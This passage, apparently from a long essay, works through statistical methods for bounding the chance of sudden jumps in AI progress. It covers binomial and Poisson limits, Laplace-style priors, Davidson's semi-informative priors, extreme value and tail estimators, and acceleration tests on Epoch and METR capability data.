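A shortcut called the rule of three replaces this formula with 3/n, where n is the number of event-free cases. For 14 years it gives 21% instead of 19%, and above about 30 cases the shortcut and the formula nearly agree. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that drug regulators expect companies to use the rule for side effects that did not appear in trials, but warns that this can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. Very rapid AI progress could likewise look more probable than it is if someone read the 19% upper limit as a forecast.

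The formula can also be used to find how many observations are needed to establish a chosen limit. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, use it to find how many patients a small trial needs. Up to 31% of patients on one cancer drug permanently lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

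Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly chance of an AI jump is below 1% takes 299 years without one. The ministry that needed a chance below 2% would have to wait 149 years. AI has existed as a research field only since 1956, and even if there had been no jumps in the 70 years since then, the limit would be 4.2% a year. A record of AI's calendar years therefore cannot support a yearly limit of 1% by itself.

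### When it has happened a few times

If k events have occurred in n cases, the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer events would have a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n−j) = 0.05, summing from j = 0 to k.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of n. This upper limit is called the Clopper-Pearson limit, and a spreadsheet can calculate it as the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. When k = 0, it reduces to the formula for quiet years.

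| Count | Share observed | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 50 technologies | 8% | 17.4% |
| 12 of 50 technologies | 24% | 36.0% |
| 12 of 38 trends | 32% | 46.1% |

Sempere's range of 8% to 24% therefore becomes 17% to 36% once we allow for chance. These limits apply to the probability that a technology ever has such a jump, not the probability that it has one next year. They also depend on each case having been classified correctly.

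Statisticians call this limit exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. Its actual confidence is usually above 95% because counts come in whole numbers, as *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) explains. This makes the interval wider, but it is better for an upper bound to be too high than too low. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) finds that the exact two-sided interval is wider than a common approximate one by about 1/n, or two percentage points for 50 cases.

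### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event in the next trial as (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of times the event has occurred in n trials. This is the same as adding two trials to the record, one with the event and one without. AI has had 14 years without the event, so the rule gives a chance of 1 in 16, or 6.3%, for the next year.

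Laplace's rule follows from a uniform prior, which means we consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely before seeing any data. The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values near 0 and 1 and adds only half an event and half a non-event to the data. Its estimate is (k + ½)/(n + 1), or 3.3% here.

Both figures are estimates, but the same priors can also give upper bounds. After 14 years without an event, someone who started with the uniform prior should be 95% sure that p is below 18.1%, and someone who started with the Jeffreys prior should be 95% sure that it is below 12.6%. The exact limit of 19.3% also corresponds to a prior that adds one event and no non-events. So the gap between 6% and 19% is mostly due to the first being an estimate and the second a bound.

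The uniform prior is hard to defend for rare events. Before any data, it gives only a 1% probability to the yearly chance being below 1%. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* points out that this prior treats the range from 0 to 0.0001 as no more likely than the range from 0.3456 to 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare edge cases.

### Events per year

When events can happen at any time, it is more natural to work with a rate. The Poisson distribution gives the chance of each possible count when events occur independently at a constant rate. If μ is the expected number of events over the whole period, its upper limit after k observed events is the solution of

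Σ μ^j e^(−μ) / j! = 0.05, summing from j = 0 to k.

The limit on μ is 3.00 for no events, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two, 7.75 for three and 9.15 for four. For k events, it equals half the 95th percentile of a chi-square distribution with 2(k + 1) degrees of freedom. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) credits the classic version to the statistician Garwood. Dividing the limit on μ by the exposure gives a limit on the rate. For the earlier example of two jumps in 2,000 technology-years, the rate limit is 6.30/2,000, or 0.31% a year.

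For AI's 14 years without an event, the upper limit on the rate is 3.00/14, or 0.214 events a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − e^(−0.214), which is again 19.3%. The rule of three gives 21% because it uses the rate itself as the probability.

Annual probabilities compound over longer periods. A chance of 1% a year becomes 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, over ten years. An upper limit of 19.3% a year becomes 88%, so the 14 quiet years barely limit the probability for the next decade.

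### How finely to divide time

Laplace's rule needs separate trials, but time has no natural division into trials, so the result depends on the length chosen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) illustrate this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* with two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 1 in 3 chance of an earthquake in the next decade. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 10 in 21, or 48%. As the trials get shorter, the answer approaches 50%.

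They disagree because their priors differ. Before seeing any data, the first seismologist gave a decade without earthquakes a 1 in 2 chance, while the second gave it a 1 in 11 chance.

Sevilla and Erdil replace the trials with a Poisson process and choose a prior on the rate that stays the same whether we measure in days or years. This prior gives no usable answer when nothing has happened, so they add one virtual event. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is then

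(1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)).

If the record starts with the first known event, that event provides no information about the rate, and the exponent becomes −S. After 14 years without an event, the rule gives a 1 in 15 chance of one in the coming year and a 42% chance in the coming decade. Even with the virtual event, the rule overstates the risk of events that we have good reason to think are rare. Sevilla and Erdil also advise against using it for forecasts that cover a much longer period than the record.

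| Method | What it assumes | Chance of a jump in year 15 | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact binomial | Same chance every year, independent years | 19.3% | 95% bound |
| Poisson limit | Constant rate, independent events | 19.3% | 95% bound |
| Laplace's rule | As for the binomial, with a uniform prior | 6.3% | Estimate |
| Jeffreys prior | As for the binomial, with more prior weight near 0 and 1 | 3.3% | Estimate |
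| Time-invariant rule | As for the Poisson limit, with one virtual event | 6.7% | Estimate |

### Choosing the exposure

Calendar years may be the wrong unit. If jumps come from research, a year with a hundred thousand researchers offers more chances than a year with a thousand. For a quiet record, the 95% limit on the chance of an event in the coming period is

1 − 0.05^(a/b),

where b is the exposure so far and a is the exposure in the coming period. The table applies this to the same 14 quiet years. Its exposure figures are invented, and for research effort they start at 1,000 researcher-years and grow by 25% a year.

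| Exposure | Past 14 years | Next year | 95% limit for next year | Time-invariant estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 14 | 1 | 19% | 7% |
| Doublings of computing power | 28 | 2 | 19% | 7% |
| Models released | 700 | 150 | 47% | 18% |
| Researcher-years | 87,000 | 22,700 | 54% | 21% |

Counting doublings of computing power gives the same limit as counting calendar years because in this example computing power doubles at a steady pace. If it doubled four times next year instead of twice, the limit would be 35%. Counting researcher-years nearly triples the calendar-year limit, since the coming year contains about a quarter as much research as the previous 14 years together.

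The right unit depends on what produces jumps. If every researcher has the same chance of making a breakthrough each year, we should count researcher-years. If ideas get harder to find, so that each doubling of total effort is about as likely as the last to produce a breakthrough, we should count doublings. When effort grows at a steady rate, doublings are evenly spaced in time, so counting them gives the same answer as counting calendar years.

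In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) also had to choose what to count as a trial when he estimated the chance of AGI by 2036. With Laplace's rule, that choice alone moved his estimate between 14% and 71%, and the highest figure came from counting each researcher-year. He preferred to count each 1% increase in total researcher-years.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

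Davidson started with the plain version of Laplace's rule. From 1956 to 2020, AI researchers had gone 64 years without building AGI, so the rule gives a 65/81 chance of another 16 years without it, and therefore a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. He rejected this result because its uniform prior implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Those odds would have been implausibly high in 1956, given how long ambitious research projects take.

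His alternative, a semi-informative prior, has four inputs. They are the date when serious attempts began, the definition of a trial, the chance of success in the first trial, and a number of virtual successes, which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. If the first-trial chance is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance in the next trial after n failures is

1/(N + n/v).

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2 and v = 1. Davidson estimated the chance of success on the first trial from other projects and discoveries. He listed 11 cases in which a scientific field achieved an ambitious goal, with a median completion time of 75 years. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year. He settled on 1 in 300 for AGI, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. After 64 failures, the yearly chance is 1 in 364, which gives a 4.2%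 chance of AGI by 2036. Counting trials by research effort instead of by year raised his central estimate to 8%, and counting them by computing power raised it to 15%. His weighted estimate across the versions was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

The start date can also matter a lot. People have tried to automate their work since antiquity, so one could start counting in 5000 BC. With a first-trial chance of 1 in 100, this lowers the probability of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%. But if we weight the years by technological progress, the almost 7,000 years before 1956 count as only 139 modern ones, and the probability is 5%.

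A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a summary of the report, calls the method useless because AGI research had no clear first trial whose chance of success could be used to estimate that of later ones. Davidson admits that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, but argues that his inputs affect the results far more than this assumption does.

A more serious weakness, which Davidson also acknowledges, is that the method ignores how close researchers are to AGI. With his central calendar-year inputs, the five additional years without AGI by the start of 2026 lower the yearly chance from 1 in 364 to 1 in 369, even though AI systems improved enormously in that time. The version based on computing power would at least respond to the industry's growth. In his cautious scenario, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036, but the largest AI projects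 have already cost far more.

Davidson estimates when AGI will arrive, but his method can also bound the chance of a jump. Suppose there is one virtual success and the first-trial chance is 0.1% a year, the figure that both AI Impacts and Sempere arrived at. After 14 years without a jump, the estimate is 1 in 1,014 and the 95% upper bound is 0.3% a year. This is far below the 19% bound from AI's record alone because it counts 1,013 years without a jump, of which 999 are virtual. Those virtual years depend on the claim that AI resembles the technologies in the sample.

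### Cases that move together and technologies that differ

The exact limit assumes that the 50 technologies are independent, but they share causes. A single war can speed up several technologies, and the 88 jumps in AI Impacts' survey came from only 63 events. If Sempere's 50 technologies fell into ten groups of five, with a correlation of 0.25 between members of a group, a standard correction from survey sampling would count them as 50/(1 + 4 × 0.25), or 25, independent cases. Four jumps in 50 would then be about as informative as two in 25, and the upper limit would rise from 17% to 23%.

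Technologies also differ in how prone they are to jumps. AI Impacts' 38 trends had 88 jumps, or about 2.3 per trend. If every trend had the same expected number of jumps, about four should have had none, but 18 had none. Some of this gap is due to events that caused several jumps at once and to trends that cover very different lengths of time, but the gap is large.

The beta-binomial model is a simple way to include such differences. Each technology has its own yearly chance of a jump, drawn from a beta distribution, and its jumps then follow the binomial distribution with that chance. Suppose the average chance is 1% a year. If all technologies are alike, each has a 9.6% chance of at least one jump in ten years. Now let the chances follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99, which also averages 1%. The chance that a randomly chosen technology has at least one jump in ten years is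 1 − 99/109, or 9.2%, slightly less than before. But one technology in twenty has a yearly chance above

1 − 0.05^(1/99) = 3.0%,

which amounts to more than 26% over ten years. So the average has barely changed, while the 95% limit for a new technology has nearly tripled. Someone who knows nothing else about the technology should still bet at 9.2%. The 26% becomes important if there is some reason to think that AI is one of the more jump-prone technologies.

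The average is also uncertain. For Sempere's 4 in 50, the upper limit on the average chance that a technology ever jumps was 17.4%. If the average is that high and individual chances follow the same kind of beta distribution (first parameter 1), 95% of technologies have a chance below 47%.

This limit depends on the assumed spread, which we cannot estimate from Sempere's data because they contain only one yes or no per technology. Four jumps in 50 technologies are equally likely whether every technology has an 8% chance of jumping or 8% of technologies are certain to jump and the others never do. To tell these cases apart, we would need repeated observations of each technology, or some other way of knowing which kind AI is.

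## Estimating how large a rare jump could be

Counting past jumps gives the same weight to every jump above the threshold, whether it was worth three years of progress or thirty. It also ignores ordinary years, which show how much a technology's progress normally varies. We can extrapolate from that variation to estimate the probability of a year more extreme than any on record, but the result depends heavily on the distribution we assume. In the worked example below, the same five years of data put the chance of a year at double the usual pace anywhere from 0.009% to an upper limit of 17%.

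### A random walk fitted to 53 technologies

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) assembled the cost histories of 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing and beer. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, such as crude oil and nuclear electricity, and fitted the same model to the other 53.

This model is called a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year, progress continues from the new level instead of returning to the old trend line.

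Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and predicts the cost τ years ahead. The shocks of the coming years add K²τ to the variance of the forecast error. The forecaster has also misjudged the drift slightly, and repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. The total is

K²(τ + τ²/m).

With five past changes, error in the estimated drift contributes a sixth of the variance one year ahead and two thirds ten years ahead. Because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few changes, the forecast error divided by the estimated K and by the square root of τ + τ²/m follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This looks like a normal distribution but has more extreme values, especially when m is small.

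Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. From each possible date in the past, they used only the five most recent yearly changes to forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, which gave them 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the average squared error was about twice as large as the formula implied. Good years also tended to come one after another. When they let each year's change include 0.63 of the previous year's shock, the errors matched those in simulated data. This match is partly a result of their having chosen 0.63 to fit the size of the errors. Separate estimates for each technology averaged only about 0.25, although most of the series were too short to estimate it well.

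They found little evidence of heavy tails, and over long horizons progress was, if anything, slightly slower than forecast. This is only limited evidence against sudden jumps, because most of the 53 technologies are chemicals and the data are about costs. Explosive power per dollar made no visible jump in 1945, so a database of costs might not have shown even the arrival of nuclear weapons. Basing forecasts on how much of a product companies have made, rather than on time, doesn't seem to improve them much. A follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), finds that the two kinds of forecast mostly err in the same direction and by similar amounts.

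### The chance of a doubled year

Suppose an AI index has gained an average of 15 points a year over five years, with a standard deviation of 4 points. How likely is a gain of 30 points or more next year?

| Method | What it assumes | Chance of 30 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | Normal shocks, with the mean and standard deviation known exactly | 0.009% |
| Student t distribution | Normal shocks, with both estimated from five years | 1.3% |
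| Cantelli's inequality | Any distribution, with both known exactly | At most 6.6% |
| Corrected inequality | Any distribution, with both estimated from five years | At most 16.7% |

A gain of 30 points is 3.75 standard deviations above the average. Under a normal distribution, that happens about once in 11,000 years. Allowing for uncertainty about the average raises the chance only to 0.03%. Allowing for uncertainty about the standard deviation as well raises it to 1.3%, because five observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. There is a 9% chance that the true standard deviation is more than twice the estimate, and if it is 8 instead of 4, the chance of a 30-point gain in a year is 3%.

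Even 1.3% is probably too low. If the squared errors are twice as large as the simple formula implies, as they were in the hindcasts, the chance rises to 3.6%. Farmer and Lafond also found that yearly improvement varies more in technologies that improve quickly. Across their 53 technologies, the standard deviation of yearly improvement was about three quarters of its average, plus a small constant. An index that gains 15 points a year should then have a standard deviation of about 11 points rather than 4, and a 30-point year would have a 15% chance under the t distribution. Five smooth years are some evidence that AI progress varies less than this, but they could also be luck.

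The t distribution gives a 0.2% chance of a lasting acceleration that brings a gain of 150 points over the next five years, twice the usual 75. The chance is so low because the model assumes constant drift, which rules out a change in the underlying process. Under that assumption, the pace can double only through a run of lucky years or a badly misjudged average.

Cantelli's inequality removes the assumption that shocks are normal. *Guaranteed Conservative Fixed Width Confidence Intervals Via Monte Carlo Sampling* (2012) states it for any random variable with mean μ and finite variance σ². The chance of a value at least k standard deviations above the mean is at most

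1/(1 + k²),

which is 6.6% when k is 3.75. No lower limit is possible without further assumptions, because one process reaches it exactly. That process gains 13.9 points in 93.4% of years and 30 points in the other 6.6%, which gives a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 4.

The same process shows why the inequality fails when the average and standard deviation are estimated. Five years in a row have a 71% chance of containing no 30-point year. Someone who saw only those years would calculate an average of 13.9 and a standard deviation of zero, and conclude that a 30-point year was impossible.

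Arithmetic also limits how extreme any value in a short record can look. In a sample of N values, none can lie more than √(N − 1) standard deviations from the sample's average, a limit that *How big should a Stress Shock be?* (2019) traces to the economist Paul Samuelson. With five annual values, the limit is two standard deviations. A record needs at least 16 annual values before any of them can lie 3.75 standard deviations from the average.

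*Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance* (Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart, 2015) describes a corrected limit that Saw and colleagues derived in 1984, which uses only the estimated mean and standard deviation and covers deviations in both directions. With five past years of data, the limit for our example is 1 in 6, and it is the same for a gain of 300 points or 3,000. If the five past years and the next one all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the most extreme, and we can't tell from the first five how extreme that year could be. With N past years the limit never falls below 1/(N + 1), so a 1% limit requires at least 99 years of data. Limits from counts need similarly long records.

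All of these methods also assume that next year will resemble the past. If the average pace doubles, as Anthropic has measured for its own models, the chance of a 30-point year is about 50%, far higher than any figure in the table.

### Extreme value theory

Statisticians who study floods or heavy rainfall have a way to extrapolate beyond the record without assuming a distribution for ordinary days. They keep only the values above a high threshold. As Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain, under mild conditions the amount by which such values exceed the threshold approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that a value above the threshold exceeds it by more than x is

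(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the chance falls as x grows. When ξ is 0, the formula becomes e^(−x/σ), an exponential decline. When ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ/|ξ|. When ξ is positive, the tail is fat. The variance is infinite if ξ is at least 0.5, so Cantelli's inequality no longer applies, and the mean is also infinite if ξ is at least 1.

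The table shows an example in which the threshold is one year ahead of trend and σ is also one year. It gives the chance that an AI advance past the threshold exceeds it by more than 2, 5, 10 or 20 years.

| Further years ahead | Shape −0.2 | Shape 0 | Shape 0.5 | Shape 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.8% | 14% | 25% | 33% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 17% |
| 10 | 0 | 0.005% | 2.8% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0 | 0.0000002% | 0.8% | 4.8% |

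If AI makes a jump of at least one year every second year on average, the yearly chance of a jump of more than eleven years is 0.002% if the shape parameter is 0, 1.4% if it is 0.5 and 4.5% if it is 1. The ministry that could drop its preparations if this chance were below 2% would therefore drop them in the first two cases but not the third.

The columns differ by a factor of about four in the first row, but in the last row shapes 0 and 1 differ by a factor of over 20 million. Most observations are like those in the first row, where the shapes are hard to tell apart. The usual estimate of the shape, ξ, has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of values above the threshold. With 30 such values and a true shape of 0.5, the standard error is 0.27, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 1. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.1 would require about 860 jumps above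 the threshold.

Lowering the threshold provides more data, but the formula holds only for extreme values. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and recommend keeping at least 20 or so values above it. They apply the methods to 3,311 rainy summer days in Padua, recorded between 1878 and 2016. Even with that much data, most of the shape estimates change noticeably with the threshold, and AI developers have produced far fewer independent advances on one consistent scale.

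### The Hill estimator

When researchers already believe that a tail is fat, they often estimate its shape with the Hill estimator. It takes the k largest values and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next largest:

ξ = (1/k) Σ ln(X_i / X_(k+1)), summing from i = 1 to k.

We can try this on the ten large, robust jumps from AI Impacts' survey, counting "over 1,000" years as 1,000 and "over 100" as 100. The smallest, the George Washington Bridge, is the threshold for the other nine. The estimate is 1.95, with a standard error of 0.65. This suggests an extremely fat tail, but the 95% interval, from 0.7 to 3.2, is too wide to be very informative. At the lower end, 3% of jumps above 100 years would also exceed 1,000 years, and at the upper end 49% would. The jumps also come from different metrics, and some are huge mainly because the earlier trend was so slow, so the estimate doesn't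 apply to AI.

The Hill estimator also cannot provide evidence that a tail is thin, because its result is always positive, even for data from a normal distribution. The result depends on k, the number of largest values used. According to *Regression estimator for the tail index* (2017), using too few makes the estimate erratic, while using too many is likely to bias it. In the simulations of *Monte Carlo-based tail exponent estimator* (2012), the Hill estimator gave poor results in some cases even with 100,000 observations.

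### Fat tails and physical limits

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, warns against relying on short records in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). When tails are fat, a few enormous events can determine the average, and a typical sample doesn't contain them. Suppose the sizes of advances follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent of 1.25 (a shape parameter of 0.8 in extreme value theory). Half of all progress then comes from advances so large that only 1 in 32 reaches that size. A record of 30 advances has a 39% chance of containing none of them. Such a record would look smooth and make progress seem much slower than it is in the long run.

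Physical limits, the usual objection to an infinite tail, lower the probability of a jump substantially only if they are close to the size of that jump. For example, developers cannot spend more than the world's entire output on computing power, and new chip factories take years to build. In the table's column for a shape of 1, an excess of more than ten years has a 9.1% chance. That chance falls to 8.2% if no excess can be larger than 100 years, to 4.5% with a limit of 20 years, and to 1.5% with a limit of 12.

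To use such a limit in an upper bound, we would need good evidence of where it lies. The limit of about 30 kelvin that physicists once expected for superconductors turned out to be far too low. A limit on one method of making progress also doesn't apply to a different method. Chemical explosives have a maximum energy, but nuclear weapons aren't bound by it because they don't use chemical energy. A cap on spending or chip supply would apply to more methods, although it still leaves room for better algorithms.

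### Records in speedrunning and machine learning

In *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla (2023) measured how much record improvements in AI varied in size. Individual AI benchmarks had too few records to reveal a pattern, so they started with speedrunning, in which players try to finish a computer game as quickly as possible. Across 1,731 world records in 25 categories, the average improvement shrank as a power of the number of earlier records.

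They then collected 1,552 improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks, with data up to November 2021, and fitted a similar model to the 254 benchmarks that had at least three improvements. To compare improvements at different error rates, they converted each rate p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The size of the t-th improvement in a benchmark's record then follows

ln(size) = α + β ln(t) + noise.

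The constant α varied between benchmarks, and β was about −0.57. The median first improvement was about 0.21 log-odds units, enough to reduce an error rate from 50% to 45%, and the tenth improvement was about a quarter as large. When Erdil and Sevilla withheld the last improvement on each benchmark and predicted it, their average error was 17%, compared with 24% for a forecast that assumed no improvement.

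The noise had a standard deviation of about 1, so the top of the range containing 95% of improvements was about 54 times the bottom. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that an improvement ten times as large as recent ones should happen at most about once in 50 records. Roughly 2% of the model's predictions were wrong by a factor of more than seven, which is what normally distributed noise would produce.

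The rate is per record, so the chance of a jump in a given period depends on how many records are set. At one in 50, a benchmark with ten new records in a year has an 18% chance of at least one such improvement. The estimate is also weak evidence about still larger jumps. With the same normal noise, a hundredfold improvement would occur about once in 100,000 records, but the regression used only 967 improvements, too few to test this. The model also excludes breaks in trend. A few speedrunning series switched abruptly from slow to fast progress, and Erdil and Sevilla left these for later work because there were too few to model.

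On ARC-AGI-3, a more recent benchmark, the record score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% between March and September 2026, a gain of 5.8 log-odds units. Even if this gain were split equally across five successive records, each step would be more than five times the median first improvement in the older data. Five such large improvements in a row would be unlikely under a model with independent noise. But ARC-AGI-3 is a hand-picked case, and its design favours steep rises in the score. A fair test of the 2023 estimate would use every benchmark launched since 2021, including those on which progress stalled.

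### Hanson's argument from ordinary innovation

The economist Robin Hanson thinks large jumps in AI are unlikely because innovation in general isn't very lumpy. In his 2022 blog post *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he argues that progress consists mostly of many small, fairly independent advances, and that the overall rate looks steady because the rare larger ones barely change the total. He makes a related argument about intelligence in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He says academics like to reduce their subjects to a simple essence, but organisms and industrial economies improve through lots of little things, and he expects intelligence to do the same.

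But overall progress can be smooth even if the sizes of advances have a heavy tail. In a Pareto distribution with a shape ξ below 1, the top fraction p of advances accounts for p^(1−ξ) of all progress. At a shape of 0.5, the top 1% contribute 10%. In AI Impacts' survey, large, robust jumps made up 1.4% of the data points and 14% of the progress in an average trend, which would correspond to a shape of about 0.54. With that shape, most progress would come from smaller advances, as Hanson says, but an advance above the threshold would still have a 3% chance of exceeding it by more than ten times the scale, compared with 0.005% if the shape were 0. The true shape for ordinary technologies may be lower, because AI Impacts looked for trends with jumps.

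Patents provide a much larger sample. Silverberg and Verspagen's *The size distribution of innovations revisited* applied extreme value statistics to patent citations and to the values patent holders reported. Economists agree that a small share of patents is worth far more than the rest, but disagree about whether the upper tail is lognormal, with a shape of 0, or a fatter Pareto tail.

Hanson has proposed using citations to test whether AI research is unusually lumpy. If it is, a few papers should collect a larger share of citations in AI than in other fields. He expects no such difference, since the distribution of citations has nearly the same shape in most disciplines once we divide each paper's citations by its field's average. But he notes that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than on the size of its advance, in which case every field would look the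 same however lumpy its progress was.

He has also argued that a single impressive advance, such as the Go program AlphaGo Zero, should hardly change estimates of how lumpy AI progress is, just as one big earthquake hardly changes the estimated distribution of earthquakes. This is right when a long record has already settled the distribution, but if the shape is uncertain, one extreme value can be strong evidence. Suppose someone gives a 90% probability to a shape of 0 and 10% to a shape of 0.5, which has a fatter tail, then sees an advance that exceeds the threshold by ten times the scale. It is about 100 times as likely under the second shape, so the probability of that shape rises from 10% to 92%.

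Hanson makes an exception for changes in the process of innovation itself. He counts four of these (natural selection, human culture, farming and industry) and thinks each arrived in one huge lump. If AI systems that do their own research are a fifth such change, the small size of most past innovations gives no upper bound on how much those systems could speed up progress.

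## Reading AI's own record for jumps and accelerations

AI's own record is short, but using it avoids comparing AI with ships and explosives. Its early cases are hard to classify. AlexNet, the image-labelling network of 2012, was a few years ahead of a trend based on only two competitions. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. DeepMind's paper on an earlier win over a professional described that win as a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away. That is a ten-year jump relative to expectations. But the main multi-machine version in the paper ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, and a trend in playing strength per dollar of hardware might have looked smoother.

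### Sudden abilities and the scoring rule

Language models brought a different dispute, over whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. For example, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no simple arithmetic right, but the version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better. If abilities appear this way, nobody can predict the next one by extrapolating from smaller models.

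*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes the jumps to the scoring rule. Many of these tasks give credit only if every part of the answer is right. If an answer has ten parts and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p^10. This is 0.1% when p is 50%, 3% at 70%, 35% at 90% and 90% at 99%, so a steady rise in p looks like a sudden new ability. Most of the jumps disappeared when the researchers gave partial credit. They also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

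The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum has no use for one that is 90% correct. A limit on jumps under one scoring rule doesn't carry over to another, as with the steep scores on ARC-AGI-3. The models in this dispute are now far behind the best ones. Analysts also mostly look for breaks in combined measures such as the ECI, which correct for much of the effect.

### How to test for a change of slope

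The simplest test for an acceleration compares one straight line through all the data with two lines, one fitted to the data before some date and the other to the data after it. Two lines always fit at least as well because they have more parameters, so the analyst either penalizes each additional parameter or checks which version better predicts data not used in the fit.

The noisier the records, the longer an acceleration takes to detect. Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year, and its pace then doubles to 30. A new record comes every two months, and records scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. After three records at the new pace, the standard error of the new slope is 8.5 points a year, so an increase of 15 could easily be chance. The standard error falls to 5.4 with four records and 2.9 with six. A doubling therefore takes about half a year to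 show up clearly, while a 30% acceleration would take about a year.

These figures assume that the analyst knows when the break occurred. An analyst who tries twenty dates and reports the most impressive one is more likely to find a break by chance, and so needs stronger evidence. A single unusually good model near the end of the data can also steepen the second line, making a one-off jump look like an acceleration.

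### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study tested for acceleration on four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks. The study compared eight curves, ranging from a single straight line (the slowest) to a hyperbola (the fastest). The others were a pair of separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line that could bend at one automatically chosen date, and four curves that steepen at different rates.

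They fitted each curve to the models released up to a starting date, which for the ECI was June 2024, and measured how well it predicted the models of the next six months. Then they added one more model to the data and repeated this. They also checked whether dropping individual observations changed which curve ranked first. They prepared the data in four ways, one of which fills in values between records so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress.

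The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of separate lines predicted best overall, showing the jump and steeper slope for reasoning models that Epoch's analysts had set out to test. The analysts can't be sure that reasoning itself was the cause, because over the same few months developers also began using much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and giving models more computing power when they answer.

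WeirdML showed no acceleration. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the statistical test could have missed an acceleration.

The date of the break is also uncertain. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, put the change in April 2024 and found that the best ECI score had risen about 90% faster since then, at roughly 15 points a year. Epoch's later estimate starts in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, so a break in April would have come before the models that supposedly caused it.

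Uncertainty about the shape of the curve matters more for an upper bound than uncertainty about the date. Several steepening curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines, and Epoch's analysts say they can't estimate the growth rate precisely. These curves give similar forecasts for the next six months but very different ones over five years. Even the best of them would not have given advance warning, because nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models before any existed.

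### METR's time horizons and their ceiling

The estimated doubling time of METR's time horizon depends on how far back the fit goes. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, gives the following values.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

METR had seen signs of this earlier. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report estimated a doubling every seven months but noted that the pace since 2024 might be one every three to five months. Only six data points supported the faster figure. The essay expects a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than total spending while it is a small share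 of the total, but not once it makes up most of it.

The individual measurements are rough. A January 2026 note on limitations (METR, 2026) puts the usual error at a factor of about two in either direction, and more for the newest models. It reports having "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. A factor of two equals one doubling, or three months of progress at the fastest rate in the table. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, because an unrepresentative task tends to affect all of them in the same way.

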